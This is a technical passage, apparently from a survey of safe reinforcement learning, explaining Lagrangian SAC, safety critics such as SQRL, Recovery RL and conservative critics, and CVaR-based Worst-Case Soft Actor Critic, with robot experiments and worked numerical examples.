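An off-policy learner could also average the cost of its latest episodes and use the result to adjust $\lambda$. That would fix only half the problem, since the actor would still rely on the critic's estimates of which actions are costly. The average would also be a less accurate measure of the current policy's cost, because SAC usually updates its policy after every step, and a 1,000-step episode can come from 1,000 slightly different policies.

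The third advantage is that the states come from the current policy. The error term in CPO's bound grows in proportion to the average difference between the policy that gathered the data and the new one. With $\delta = 0.01$, that difference is at most 0.07, measured as total variation distance on a scale from 0 to 1. For a replay buffer filled by older policies it might be 0.5, which would make a bound that is already too loose to be informative seven times looser.

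Old states in the buffer can also move the multiplier $\lambda$ in the wrong direction, even with perfect critics. Suppose the discounted cost limit is 2.5 and half the states in the buffer come from unsafe early policies. Those states lie among hazards, so even the current, cautious policy has an expected future cost of 4 from them. From the states it now visits, its expected cost is 1.5. The buffer average is 2.75, so $\lambda$ rises although the policy is well within the limit. If the early policies were cautious and the current one is unsafe, $\lambda$ falls when it should rise.

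### SAC-Lagrangian on a walking robot

An off-policy counterpart had appeared by 2020 and was tested mainly on a physical robot. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combined soft actor-critic (SAC) with a Lagrange multiplier to train the Minitaur, the small four-legged robot on which Haarnoja and colleagues had tested SAC. Falls can break its motors, and getting up takes more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode.

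Their safety signal has the opposite sign to a cost. It is the margin left before the torso tilts too far,

$$f(s,a) = \min\big(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\; 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\big),$$

and the constraint is that its average should not be negative. One critic, $Q_r$, learns the future reward and another, $S$, learns the future margin, so that $-S$ does the job of a cost critic. The actor minimises

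$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[-Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\, S(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer, while SAC's separate entropy term keeps the actions varied. The multiplier minimises $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[\lambda f(s,a)]$. It therefore falls when the average margin is positive and rises when it is negative.

In the second loss, the current policy's choice of action has no effect on $f$, because pitch and roll are part of the stored state. The multiplier therefore responds to the average tilt in the buffer, whichever policies produced it. Suppose the robot exceeds the allowed tilt by 2° on average for 10,000 steps and then stays 2° inside it. If the buffer keeps everything, $\lambda$ continues to rise for another 10,000 steps after the robot has become safe. If the robot instead started within the limit and later exceeded it, the same delay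 would keep $\lambda$ from rising while the robot was unsafe.

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a set of off-policy methods for simulated driving, uses the version in which $\lambda$ is updated from the cost critic's estimate for the current policy's actions. This removes the delay but makes $\lambda$ depend on the critic. In line with Borkar's condition, the multiplier also learns much more slowly than the actor, with a step size of 0.00001 compared with the actor's 0.0003. Because $\lambda$ starts at zero, it takes 100,000 updates to reach 1 when the estimated cost is 1 above the limit, and cost has little effect on the actor in the meantime.

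The Minitaur robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in about 1.5 hours. It needed roughly 60,000 steps for each direction, whereas Haarnoja and colleagues had needed 160,000 for one. Nobody had to touch the robot in two of the three runs, and the third needed two resets. On a soft mattress and on doormats, training took 4.5 to 5.5 hours and 20 to 30 resets.

Most of this success comes from parts of the system other than the safety constraint. A scheduler chose the walking direction that would bring the robot back towards the middle of its area, and a hand-designed controller stood it up after falls. Ha and colleagues credit the faster learning to updating the policy at every step. They tested the constraint separately in simulation, with five runs per setting. SAC-Lagrangian learned to walk with about 40 falls, against more than 100 for SAC without any safety term. SAC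 with the best fixed penalty weight fell even less often, but finding that weight on a real robot would cause falls. The constraint also limits only average tilt, so it sets no limit on the number of falls.

### Reward, cost and the number of steps

On-policy methods remained the majority. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) collected safe reinforcement learning algorithms into one software library, with 13 on-policy constrained methods and three off-policy ones, the Lagrangian versions of SAC and of two related algorithms. A later list, OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms*, has nine off-policy methods and the same 13 on-policy ones.

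The library's tests show how much data most constrained methods discard. In six of the tasks, simulated robots earn reward for moving fast. Without a constraint, the average rewards on these six were as follows.

| Task | SAC, 1 million steps | PPO, 1 million steps | PPO, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,456 | 4,296 | 5,978 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,489 | 3,507 | 6,922 |
| Hopper | 3,598 | 2,680 | 2,337 |
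| Humanoid | 6,040 | 1,106 | 9,116 |
| Swimmer | 46 | 113 | 120 |
| Walker2d | 4,419 | 3,806 | 6,240 |

After a million steps, SAC was ahead on five of the six tasks. With ten times the data, PPO overtook it on three of those five, but not on HalfCheetah or Hopper. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023) attributes this general pattern to the reuse of data throughout training.

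On the Ant task, with a cost limit of 25 for going too fast, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 3,262 at an average cost of 12 after ten million steps. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 958. The limit was harder to meet in navigation. CPO's final policies exceeded it on all eight tasks of the Safety Gym type, and PPO-Lagrangian's on five. In a second suite, from *Safety-Gymnasium* by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), CPO ended above the limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on six, even though PPO-Lagrangian's cost varied more during training. Fresh data therefore don't ensure that a learner meets the limit.

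These figures don't show how SAC-Lagrangian compares with on-policy methods at equal cost, because they report SAC's reward only without a constraint, and all the constrained results are for on-policy methods. Yang and colleagues included that kind of comparison when they tested Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic.

The strongest argument for off-policy learning is that it needs less interaction with the environment. Zhang and colleagues built SafeRL-Kit around off-policy methods partly because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian need tens of millions of steps. Ray and colleagues, whose own baselines were all on-policy, concede that model-free methods without a replay buffer "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". A replay buffer lets the agent learn from the same unsafe event many times.

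The difference is large on hardware. The Minitaur took about 80,000 steps an hour, including the time it spent getting up. At that rate, the ten million steps that Ray and colleagues used to train their simpler robots would take 125 hours, and the 100 million they used for Doggo would take 52 days without a break.

Harm also accumulates over a long training run. Ten million steps make 10,000 episodes, so a learner that keeps exactly to a limit of 25 throughout takes 250,000 unsafe steps. In the OmniSafe tests, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 56 per episode on the easier task of steering the simplest robot to a goal. An agent that ignored cost and behaved like that for a million steps would take about 56,000 unsafe steps, less than a quarter as many. On a harder button-pressing task, where PPO's average cost was 374, it would take about 374,000 unsafe steps in a million, more than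 the constrained learner takes in ten million.

Whether cost per episode or total training cost matters more depends on the application. A battery limits the energy available for each trip, and running out is a problem even if training is short. If each unsafe step wears out the robot a little, the total matters more. Even then, off-policy methods reduce the total less on difficult tasks, where they also need more data. At an average training cost of 56 per episode, a little over twice the limit, the 4,500 full episodes that Yang and colleagues used on the harder Safety Gym tasks add up to a total cost of about 250,000.

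## Safety critics that block risky actions, from 2020

A Lagrange multiplier changes the agent's actions only through training. If a half-trained actor proposes a dangerous action, the agent takes it, and λ rises afterwards. In 2020, three groups began to use the safety critic when the agent acts as well. The critic scores each proposed action, and if the score is too high, the agent does something else. Because this check applies to the behaviour policy, it is meant to reduce the cost incurred during training.

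All three groups use the binary cost from Geibel and Wysotzki's error-state method, counting a fall, a dropped object or a collision as an error, so the expected cost return is again the probability of failure. This probability determines the whole distribution of the cost return. Unlike Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, these methods therefore don't need to estimate the tail separately.

### SQRL

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues introduced safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL) in *Learning to be Safe*. The critic obeys a Bellman equation for the discounted probability of failure,

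$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_c\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor used only for safety. A failure state has the value 1 and nothing follows it. Anywhere else, the score is the average score of what comes next, reduced by $\gamma_c$. At $\gamma_c = 0.7$, an action with a 20% chance of an immediate fall and no later danger scores 0.14.

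Training has two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises where failure is tolerable, for instance in simulation or with the robot moving slowly. SAC learns the practice task while the safety critic learns which actions lead to failure. The agent then moves to the real task, and from the first step it acts with a masked policy:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_c(s,a) \le \omega, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

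Here ω is the risk threshold. A robot has infinitely many possible actions, so the agent samples a handful of candidates from the actor, discards those that score above ω and picks among the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the actor. If every candidate scores above ω, it takes the one with the lowest score. The actor is also trained, using a Lagrange multiplier, to propose actions that meet the threshold. During pre-training the agent looks for candidates just below ω, because data about borderline cases is the most useful for training the critic.

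Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. In a two-dimensional task, an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%. In the second task, a Minitaur robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC, which had the same practice but no safety critic. In the third task, a robotic hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC performed the task better.

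These rates exclude falls during pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for the Minitaur. Fine-tuning took another 500,000 steps, or at least 1,000 episodes, so a fall in 5% of episodes would mean at least 50 falls.

The threshold ω gives the user some control. In the lava task, the agent took the long way round with ω at 0.05 and crossed the bridge with ω at 0.2.

### Pessimism from old data

SQRL stores all its experience for SAC in one large replay buffer but trains the safety critic on a second, smaller buffer that holds only trajectories from the latest policy. This gives up some of the sample efficiency of off-policy learning. Srinivasan and colleagues chose this design because a critic trained on a buffer full of unsafe behaviour from older policies would overestimate the risk of cautious actions.

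Suppose a robot takes a short, careful step. Its current policy would take another careful step next, which has a score of 0.02, so at $\gamma_c = 0.7$ the correct score for the first step is $0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.014$. But in 60% of the records of this situation, early policies lunged forward next, and a lunge scores 0.4. A critic trained on the recorded next actions would score the first step at $0.7 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.02)$, or about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would refuse a step that is almost harmless.

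An off-policy critic that samples a new next action should avoid this problem. SQRL's code does this, but it samples from the actor without the mask, because early in training the critic rejected most of the safe actions. The critic therefore predicts failures for an unfiltered policy that is never used to act, which should raise its scores. Sampling new actions also doesn't change the states in the buffer. Many of them are close to failure, and a network that fits them well may fit the current policy's states badly. Srinivasan and colleagues found in practice that the small buffer seemed to give better estimates of failure.

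### The theorem and the discount

The paper proves that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below ω. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the pre-training data cover every state and action met later, and that each safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state. Srinivasan and colleagues make these assumptions only for the analysis, not the experiments, and the first two remove most of the difficulty. The second fails when a robot has to walk faster than it did in pre-training and reaches states the data don't cover, and the third fails when a robot has already tipped too far to have a safe action left.

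Another assumption is that any action that can lead into a failure state does so with a probability above ω, which excludes small risks. Without it, a policy can pass the test at every step and still be almost certain to fail. With SQRL's default settings, $\gamma_c = 0.7$ and ω = 0.1, a robot with a constant 4.7% chance of falling at each step has a score of 0.099. This is below ω, so the mask never blocks an action, yet the robot has less than a 1% chance of staying upright for 100 steps, and Minitaur episodes last up to 500.

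Small risks can add up this way because discounting gives little weight to distant failures. With a discount of 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps counts as a risk of only 0.12. With a discount of 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen in seven steps counts as 0.08, which is low enough for the critic to allow the action.

The method can still prevent the fall, because the critic scores every new action and the block takes effect once the fall is within six steps. Whether that is soon enough depends on the machine. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds to stop, which is 40 steps if it chooses an action ten times a second. A six-step warning would come far too late. For an inevitable crash 40 steps ahead to score above 0.1, the discount would have to be at least about 0.945.

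The discount can also be too high. When Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues mapped a critic's scores at several discounts, they found that too high a discount spread raised scores over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a robot will fall within a fixed number of future steps. A fall at the end of that window counts as much as one at the start. In simulation, the method reduced the falls of a four-legged robot facing pushes and unfamiliar ground. Its actor, however, learns with on-policy PPO.

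### Recovery RL

SQRL asks a single actor both to earn reward and to stay safe. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy minimises the safety critic's score and ignores reward. At each step the task policy proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, and control switches according to

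$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_c(s,a_{\text{task}}) \le \omega, \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{rec}}$ comes from the recovery policy. Control returns to the task policy as soon as one of its proposals passes. When SQRL finds no acceptable candidate, it can only pick the least bad of the actor's own ideas. Recovery RL has a policy trained to get out of trouble.

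Switching between policies creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away instead. If the learner stores only the executed action, the task policy gets no feedback on its proposal and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore stores the transition twice, with the executed action to train the safety critic and with the proposed action to train the task policy. The task policy is trained as if driving into the wall had made the robot back away. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

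Relabelling suits off-policy learning because the task policy then learns in a consistent, though altered, environment. A policy trained this way is safe only while the recovery policy is active, because during training the risky actions it proposed led only to delay. Its test cost therefore means little unless the recovery policy stays on during evaluation.

The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded transitions, some of which contain violations. For a task in which a simulated robot has to pull one block from among others without toppling any, Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained a violation. They found that performance suffered badly without this pre-training, and much less when they kept it but stopped updating the two networks afterwards. As few as 1,000 transitions were enough for the pre-training.

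The Recovery RL paper compared the methods by the number of successes divided by the number of violations, after adding one to each. On six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. That ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. For example, an agent with 100 successes scores 101 if it has no violations and 10.1 if it has nine. Still, the comparison is a fair test of the two-policy design, because nearly all the rival methods used the same pre-trained critic. One of those rivals was a version of SQRL without its practice phase.

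The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target, guided by camera images, without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. The test compared it only with unconstrained SAC and a Lagrangian method. Before training, the researchers collected 6,000 transitions by repeatedly steering the arm towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of these contained violations.

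Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the block task, it was in control in more than 95% of cases, so the critic had detected the danger, but too late or without enough information for the recovery policy to prevent the violation. On the physical robot, the critic missed every collision and the recovery policy was never in control, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. With the discount of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05 used there, the critic can't detect even a certain collision more than five steps ahead. Across all their tasks, this limit ranges from two to eight steps.

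### Conservative Safety Critics

If a critic is going to be wrong, it had better be wrong on the safe side. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train theirs to overestimate failure. Their loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c(s,a) - y)^2\big] + w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

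where $y$ is the usual Bellman target, $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer and $w$ sets the degree of caution. The first term fits the data. The second lowers the scores of actions in the buffer and raises those of actions that the current policy would take. It comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, which uses the opposite sign to keep reward estimates low. Actions that the policy favours and the buffer lacks are the ones whose scores the critic has to extrapolate, so they get the largest increase.

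The overestimate holds on average and not for every action. For a critic stored as a table, the loss is lowest at

$$Q_c(s,a) = y + w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the buffer. Take two actions with targets of 0.05 and 0.10, equally common in the buffer, and a policy that chooses the safer one 60% of the time. At $w = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the safer action gets a score of 0.15 and the riskier one a score of 0. The policy's average score has risen from 0.07 to 0.09, as intended, but the ranking is now wrong. The distortion fades as new data bring the buffer into line with the policy.

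To act, the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score among those that pass. If none passes, it takes the lowest score anyway. The threshold changes during training:

$$\omega = (1-\gamma)\,(d - \hat V_c),$$

where $d$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\hat V_c$ is the failure rate in the latest round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, ω is 0.0002, which is finer than a neural network's estimates are likely to be. If the failure rate exceeds the limit, ω is negative and no action can pass. In practice, then, the agent probably spends much of its time choosing the safest-looking of 100 samples.

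The actor learns by a trust-region update like CPO's, so only the critic is off-policy. The bound on the new policy's probability of failure also resembles CPO's:

$$V_c(\pi') \le d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The guarantee holds with high probability. Here ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate with a finite sample, Δ is the average overestimate, and the last term is CPO's, with the same meaning of δ and ε. Δ is meant to be large enough to cancel the last term, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues calculate the required size using their only general bound on ε, which is 2. With their settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, Δ has to be at least 28, but they cap the critic's scores at 1, so the condition for the guarantee cannot be met unless ε is very small. They also concede that the limit of 100 samples breaks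 the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On five simulated tasks, with four runs each, the method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or higher reward. The tasks included pushing a block without toppling it and walking without falling. Some failures occurred even with $d = 0$, most of them in about the first 500 episodes. Results were nearly the same at $w = 0.05$, 0.5 and 5, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the overestimate and how much from picking the best of 100 samples.

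### Learning about failure without failing

García and Fernández objected that the error-state method requires an agent to fail in order to learn about failure. The same objection applies to these critics, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept it. Blocking also tends to make errors of excessive caution persist. If the critic wrongly scores an action as safe, the agent takes it, fails and learns, but if the critic wrongly scores an action as dangerous, the agent avoids it and never collects the data that would correct the score. This excessive caution may be one reason why SAC outperformed SQRL on the cube.

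Most solutions move the failures to a setting where they do less harm. SQRL uses an easier practice task, and Recovery RL uses collisions staged under supervision. *SLAC* (2025) moves them into simulation. A simulated robot first learns a repertoire of movements, with penalties for collisions, excessive force and large or abrupt actions, and the real robot then learns its task by combining these movements. The same penalties were used for every task, but they cover only dangers that someone anticipated.

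Failures can also be generated synthetically. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes work that uses a generative model to turn recordings of successful attempts into failures, each paired with a correction. Filters then remove physically implausible corrections. The kinds of failure a critic learns from such data depend on the generative model. Another option is to restrict the behaviour policy to a set already known to be safe, but someone has to supply that set.

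### Real robots in 2026

Recovery RL's combination of a safety critic with a recovery policy trained beforehand is the one that has most clearly been used on hardware. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) applies it to robot arms, using a critic based on a learned model of the environment, and reports far fewer failures that needed human help, such as spilled water or broken glass.

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) address the critic's blind spots, which were a problem for Recovery RL on the da Vinci robot. Their network outputs a risk score and estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much evidence supports that score. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or little evidence supports the score. It learned from 200 recoveries that people performed by remote control near the point of failure.

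A robot arm then learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching a motherboard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policy. The SQRL-style method combines a critic like SQRL's with SEVI's recovery policy.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Final success rate |
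|---|---|---|
| SAC | 49 | 61% |
| SQRL-style | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk score only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

Almost all the improvement over the SQRL-style critic comes from the uncertainty estimate. The count of 15 excludes the 50 failed attempts that Shithil and Liu used to set the thresholds before training.

Shithil and Liu also tested the critics on recorded attempts, some with unfamiliar objects and cable layouts. They scored each critic by averaging the share of unsafe attempts it flagged and the share of safe attempts it passed, so guessing scores 0.5. In unfamiliar conditions, the SQRL-style critic's score fell from 0.70 to 0.58, and SEVI's fell from 0.84 to 0.74. SEVI scored higher there mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It flagged only 57% of the unsafe attempts, against 51% for the SQRL-style critic. Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee against violations.

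All of these systems depend on a recovery policy that works. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery controller failed in 8.7% of its interventions. None of the five comparison methods reached the target reward in any of ten runs. The paper's own method reached it in every run, with 43 times fewer falls than PPO, partly because it imitates only successful recoveries. The method is on-policy and has been tested only in simulation.

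Sometimes no action is safe, and the least likely failure may not be the least harmful one. *FAITH* (2026) presents a safety filter for a humanoid robot. When no action passes, the filter steers the robot towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. When pushed hard in simulation, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from where a person would be standing. In a gentler walking test, it had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. The researchers also demonstrated the same policies on a physical Unitree G1.

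## Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, 2021

When costs add up over an episode, rather than a single failure ending it, the mean cost no longer determines the risk. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (*WCSAC*; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) therefore modifies SAC-Lagrangian to limit the mean cost of the worst outcomes instead of the mean cost of all outcomes.

### A limit on the mean in two steps

Yang and colleagues motivate the change with a two-state problem that lasts two steps. At each step the agent either moves to the other state, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays, for a reward and cost of 0. The cost limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, which meets the limit. But it moves twice in $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%, of episodes, and each of those episodes costs 2, which exceeds the limit. (A policy that used up the whole limit would move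 with probability 0.975 and exceed it in 95% of episodes.) The excess is only 0.05 each time, so the example illustrates how often a policy can break the limit rather than by how much.

Now apply the limit to the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes. If the agent moves with probability $p$, a share $p^2$ of episodes cost 2. When $p^2$ is below 0.1, the worst tenth contains all of these, plus enough one-move episodes to make up the number, and its mean cost is

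$$\frac{2p^2 + (0.1 - p^2)}{0.1} = 1 + 10p^2 .$$

This stays within 1.95 only if $p$ is at most about 0.31. The share of episodes over the limit falls from 81% to 9.5%, and the mean reward falls from 1.8 to 0.62.

The agent can avoid part of that loss. If every episode starts in the same state, it can always move at the first step and then move back with probability 0.095. The worst tenth again has a mean cost of 1.95, but the mean reward is now 1.095. The reward lost to a tail constraint therefore depends on how well the learner searches among the policies that satisfy it. The set of such policies shrinks as risk aversion increases, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason risk aversion makes the trade-off between reward and cost sharper.

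### Conditional value-at-risk

The quantity in the example is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. For a cost return $C$ with a continuous distribution function $F$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C \mid C \ge F^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\big].$$

The threshold $F^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cost that a fraction α of episodes exceed, and CVaR is the mean cost beyond it. This mean can't be lower than the threshold, so a policy whose CVaR is within the limit exceeds that limit in at most a fraction α of episodes, or one in ten when α = 0.1.

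Estimating CVaR by running episodes is expensive. Out of 1,000 episodes, only 100 say anything about the worst tenth, and the learner would need a new estimate after every update of the policy. WCSAC instead assumes that the cost return from each state and action follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean $Q_c(s,a)$ and variance $V_c(s,a)$. CVaR then has an exact formula:

$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V_c(s,a)} .$$

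Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. The fraction depends only on α and equals 1.755 for α = 0.1, 0.798 for α = 0.5 and 0.195 for α = 0.9. At α = 1 it is zero, and WCSAC reduces to SAC-Lagrangian.

This reserves part of the limit for episodes that cost more than average. With an episode limit of 15 over 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted limit is 1.5. If the discounted cost has a standard deviation of 0.6, its mean can be at most 1.38 at α = 0.9, 1.02 at α = 0.5, and 0.45 at α = 0.1.

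### Learning a variance

WCSAC trains one network for the mean and another for the variance. The mean obeys the usual Bellman equation. The variance has a Bellman equation of its own, which comes from squaring $C = c + \gamma C'$, where $C'$ is the cost return from the next step, taking the expectation and subtracting the squared mean:

$$V_c(s,a) = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[V_c'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c'^2] - Q_c(s,a)^2 .$$

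The primes mark values at the next state and action. Substituting $Q_c(s,a) = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c']$ makes most of the terms cancel:

$$V_c(s,a) = \gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[V_c'] + \mathrm{Var}[Q_c']\big).$$

So the variance comes from uncertainty about which state is next and uncertainty about the costs after that. Suppose an action costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a quiet state, with mean future cost 2 and variance 1, or a crowded one, with mean 6 and variance 5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the mean is $1 + 0.99 \times 4 = 4.96$. The variance is $0.99^2 \times (3 + 4)$, about 6.9, where 3 is the average variance of the two states and 4 is the variance between their means. The standard deviation is about 2.6, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 9.6, nearly twice the mean.

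To train the networks, the learner needs a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from its target. WCSAC uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves on a line, its square is

$$(Q_1 - Q_2)^2 + \big(\sqrt{V_1} - \sqrt{V_2}\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error, which trains the mean network. The second compares standard deviations and trains the variance network.

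That second term can make the learner underestimate rare dangers, because the learner normally computes its target from a single recorded transition, not from the full expectation. Suppose an action leads to a future cost of 100 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The mean is 1 and the true standard deviation is about 10. The single-transition variance target is 9,999 in the bad case and −1 in every other. Since −1 has no real square root, the learner has to replace it with zero or a value close to zero. The loss is then smallest when the predicted standard deviation equals the average of the targets' square roots, $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, a tenth of the true value. At α = 0.1 the estimated CVaR is about 2.8, whereas the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes is 10. This kind of error comes from the loss, so it would remain even if costs did follow a bell curve from most states.

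### The actor and the multiplier

The rest of the algorithm is SAC-Lagrangian with $\Gamma_\alpha$ in place of $Q_c$. The actor minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\beta \log \pi(a\mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\,\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)\big],$$

and the multiplier minimises $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[\lambda(\bar d - \Gamma_\alpha(s,a))]$.

The actor's objective now favours actions with predictable costs. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, one action might have reward value 10, mean cost 1.2 and cost standard deviation 1, while another has 9.8, 1.4 and 0.2. SAC-Lagrangian scores them 8.8 and 8.4 and favours the first. WCSAC at α = 0.1 scores them about 7.0 and 8.0 and favours the second, despite its lower reward value and higher mean cost.

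Training follows the same steps as SAC but also updates the mean and variance networks and $\lambda$. Yang and colleagues advise setting a low minimum for the policy's entropy, or no minimum, because the policy's randomness adds to the risk.

The paper defines a policy as safe if its CVaR is within the limit at every step, but the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ using the average CVaR over a batch. Suppose half of all starting positions lead to a cost of exactly 0 and the other half to exactly 20, with a limit of 15 and no discounting. The cost from any one starting position has zero variance, so its CVaR is 0 or 20 whatever α is. The average over starting positions is 10, so $\lambda$ falls even though half of all episodes cost 20. An average of CVaRs from separate states is never higher than the CVaR of all the episodes together, so this error can only make a policy look safer than it is.

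A successor, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), avoids the problem by measuring the cost of whole episodes. It keeps the CVaR constraint but adjusts the multiplier using the CVaR of those measured costs, and it replaces the Gaussian critic with one that learns quantiles. The paper reports the lowest cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

### The debt to Worst Cases Policy Gradients

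Most of the cost critic comes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, by Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019). They had already combined a Gaussian critic with the variance equation, the Wasserstein loss and a closed formula for CVaR, and trained it off-policy from a replay buffer. They built on DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy picks a single action in each state.

Tang and colleagues applied all this to the reward. Their agent has no separate cost or cost limit, and maximises the mean return of its worst outcomes. In simulated driving, a collision gave a reward of −50, a completed manoeuvre gave a positive reward that shrank with time, and failing to complete it gave 0. When they tried a collision reward of −1,000, the cars often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. WCSAC addresses the difficulty of choosing a penalty by using a separate cost and an adaptive multiplier.

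In the earlier method, the risk level α is an input to the networks, and training draws a new value for each episode, so a user can make a single policy more or less cautious after training. WCSAC needs a new training run for every α.

Tang and colleagues tested their policies in traffic that was faster or denser than in training, with 100 trials per setting. In left turns across oncoming traffic, the policy at α = 0.1 never crashed and always finished, while PPO crashed in up to 49% of trials. In highway merges, the policy at α = 0.1 crashed in at most 1% of trials but completed only 5% to 11%. It avoided collisions there largely by keeping the car out of the traffic. At α = 0.6, it completed 70% to 94% of merges and crashed in at most 2%. Plain DDPG completed 95% to 99% and crashed in 1% to 5%.

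At α = 1, the risk-neutral setting, the method should match DDPG because both maximise the mean. But in the left turn under training conditions, it crashed in 15% of trials, while DDPG crashed in none. Lowering α therefore appears to help more when the baseline is the same network at α = 1 than when it is DDPG.

The printed formula also contains an error. It multiplies the standard deviation by $\varphi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, when the correct factor is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))/\alpha$. The printed factor is 0.74 instead of 1.755 at α = 0.1, and 0.29 instead of zero at α = 1. If the code matched the paper, setting α between 0 and 1 gave true risk levels only between about 0.5 and 0.84. The error may be only a misprint, and Yang and colleagues use the correct factor.

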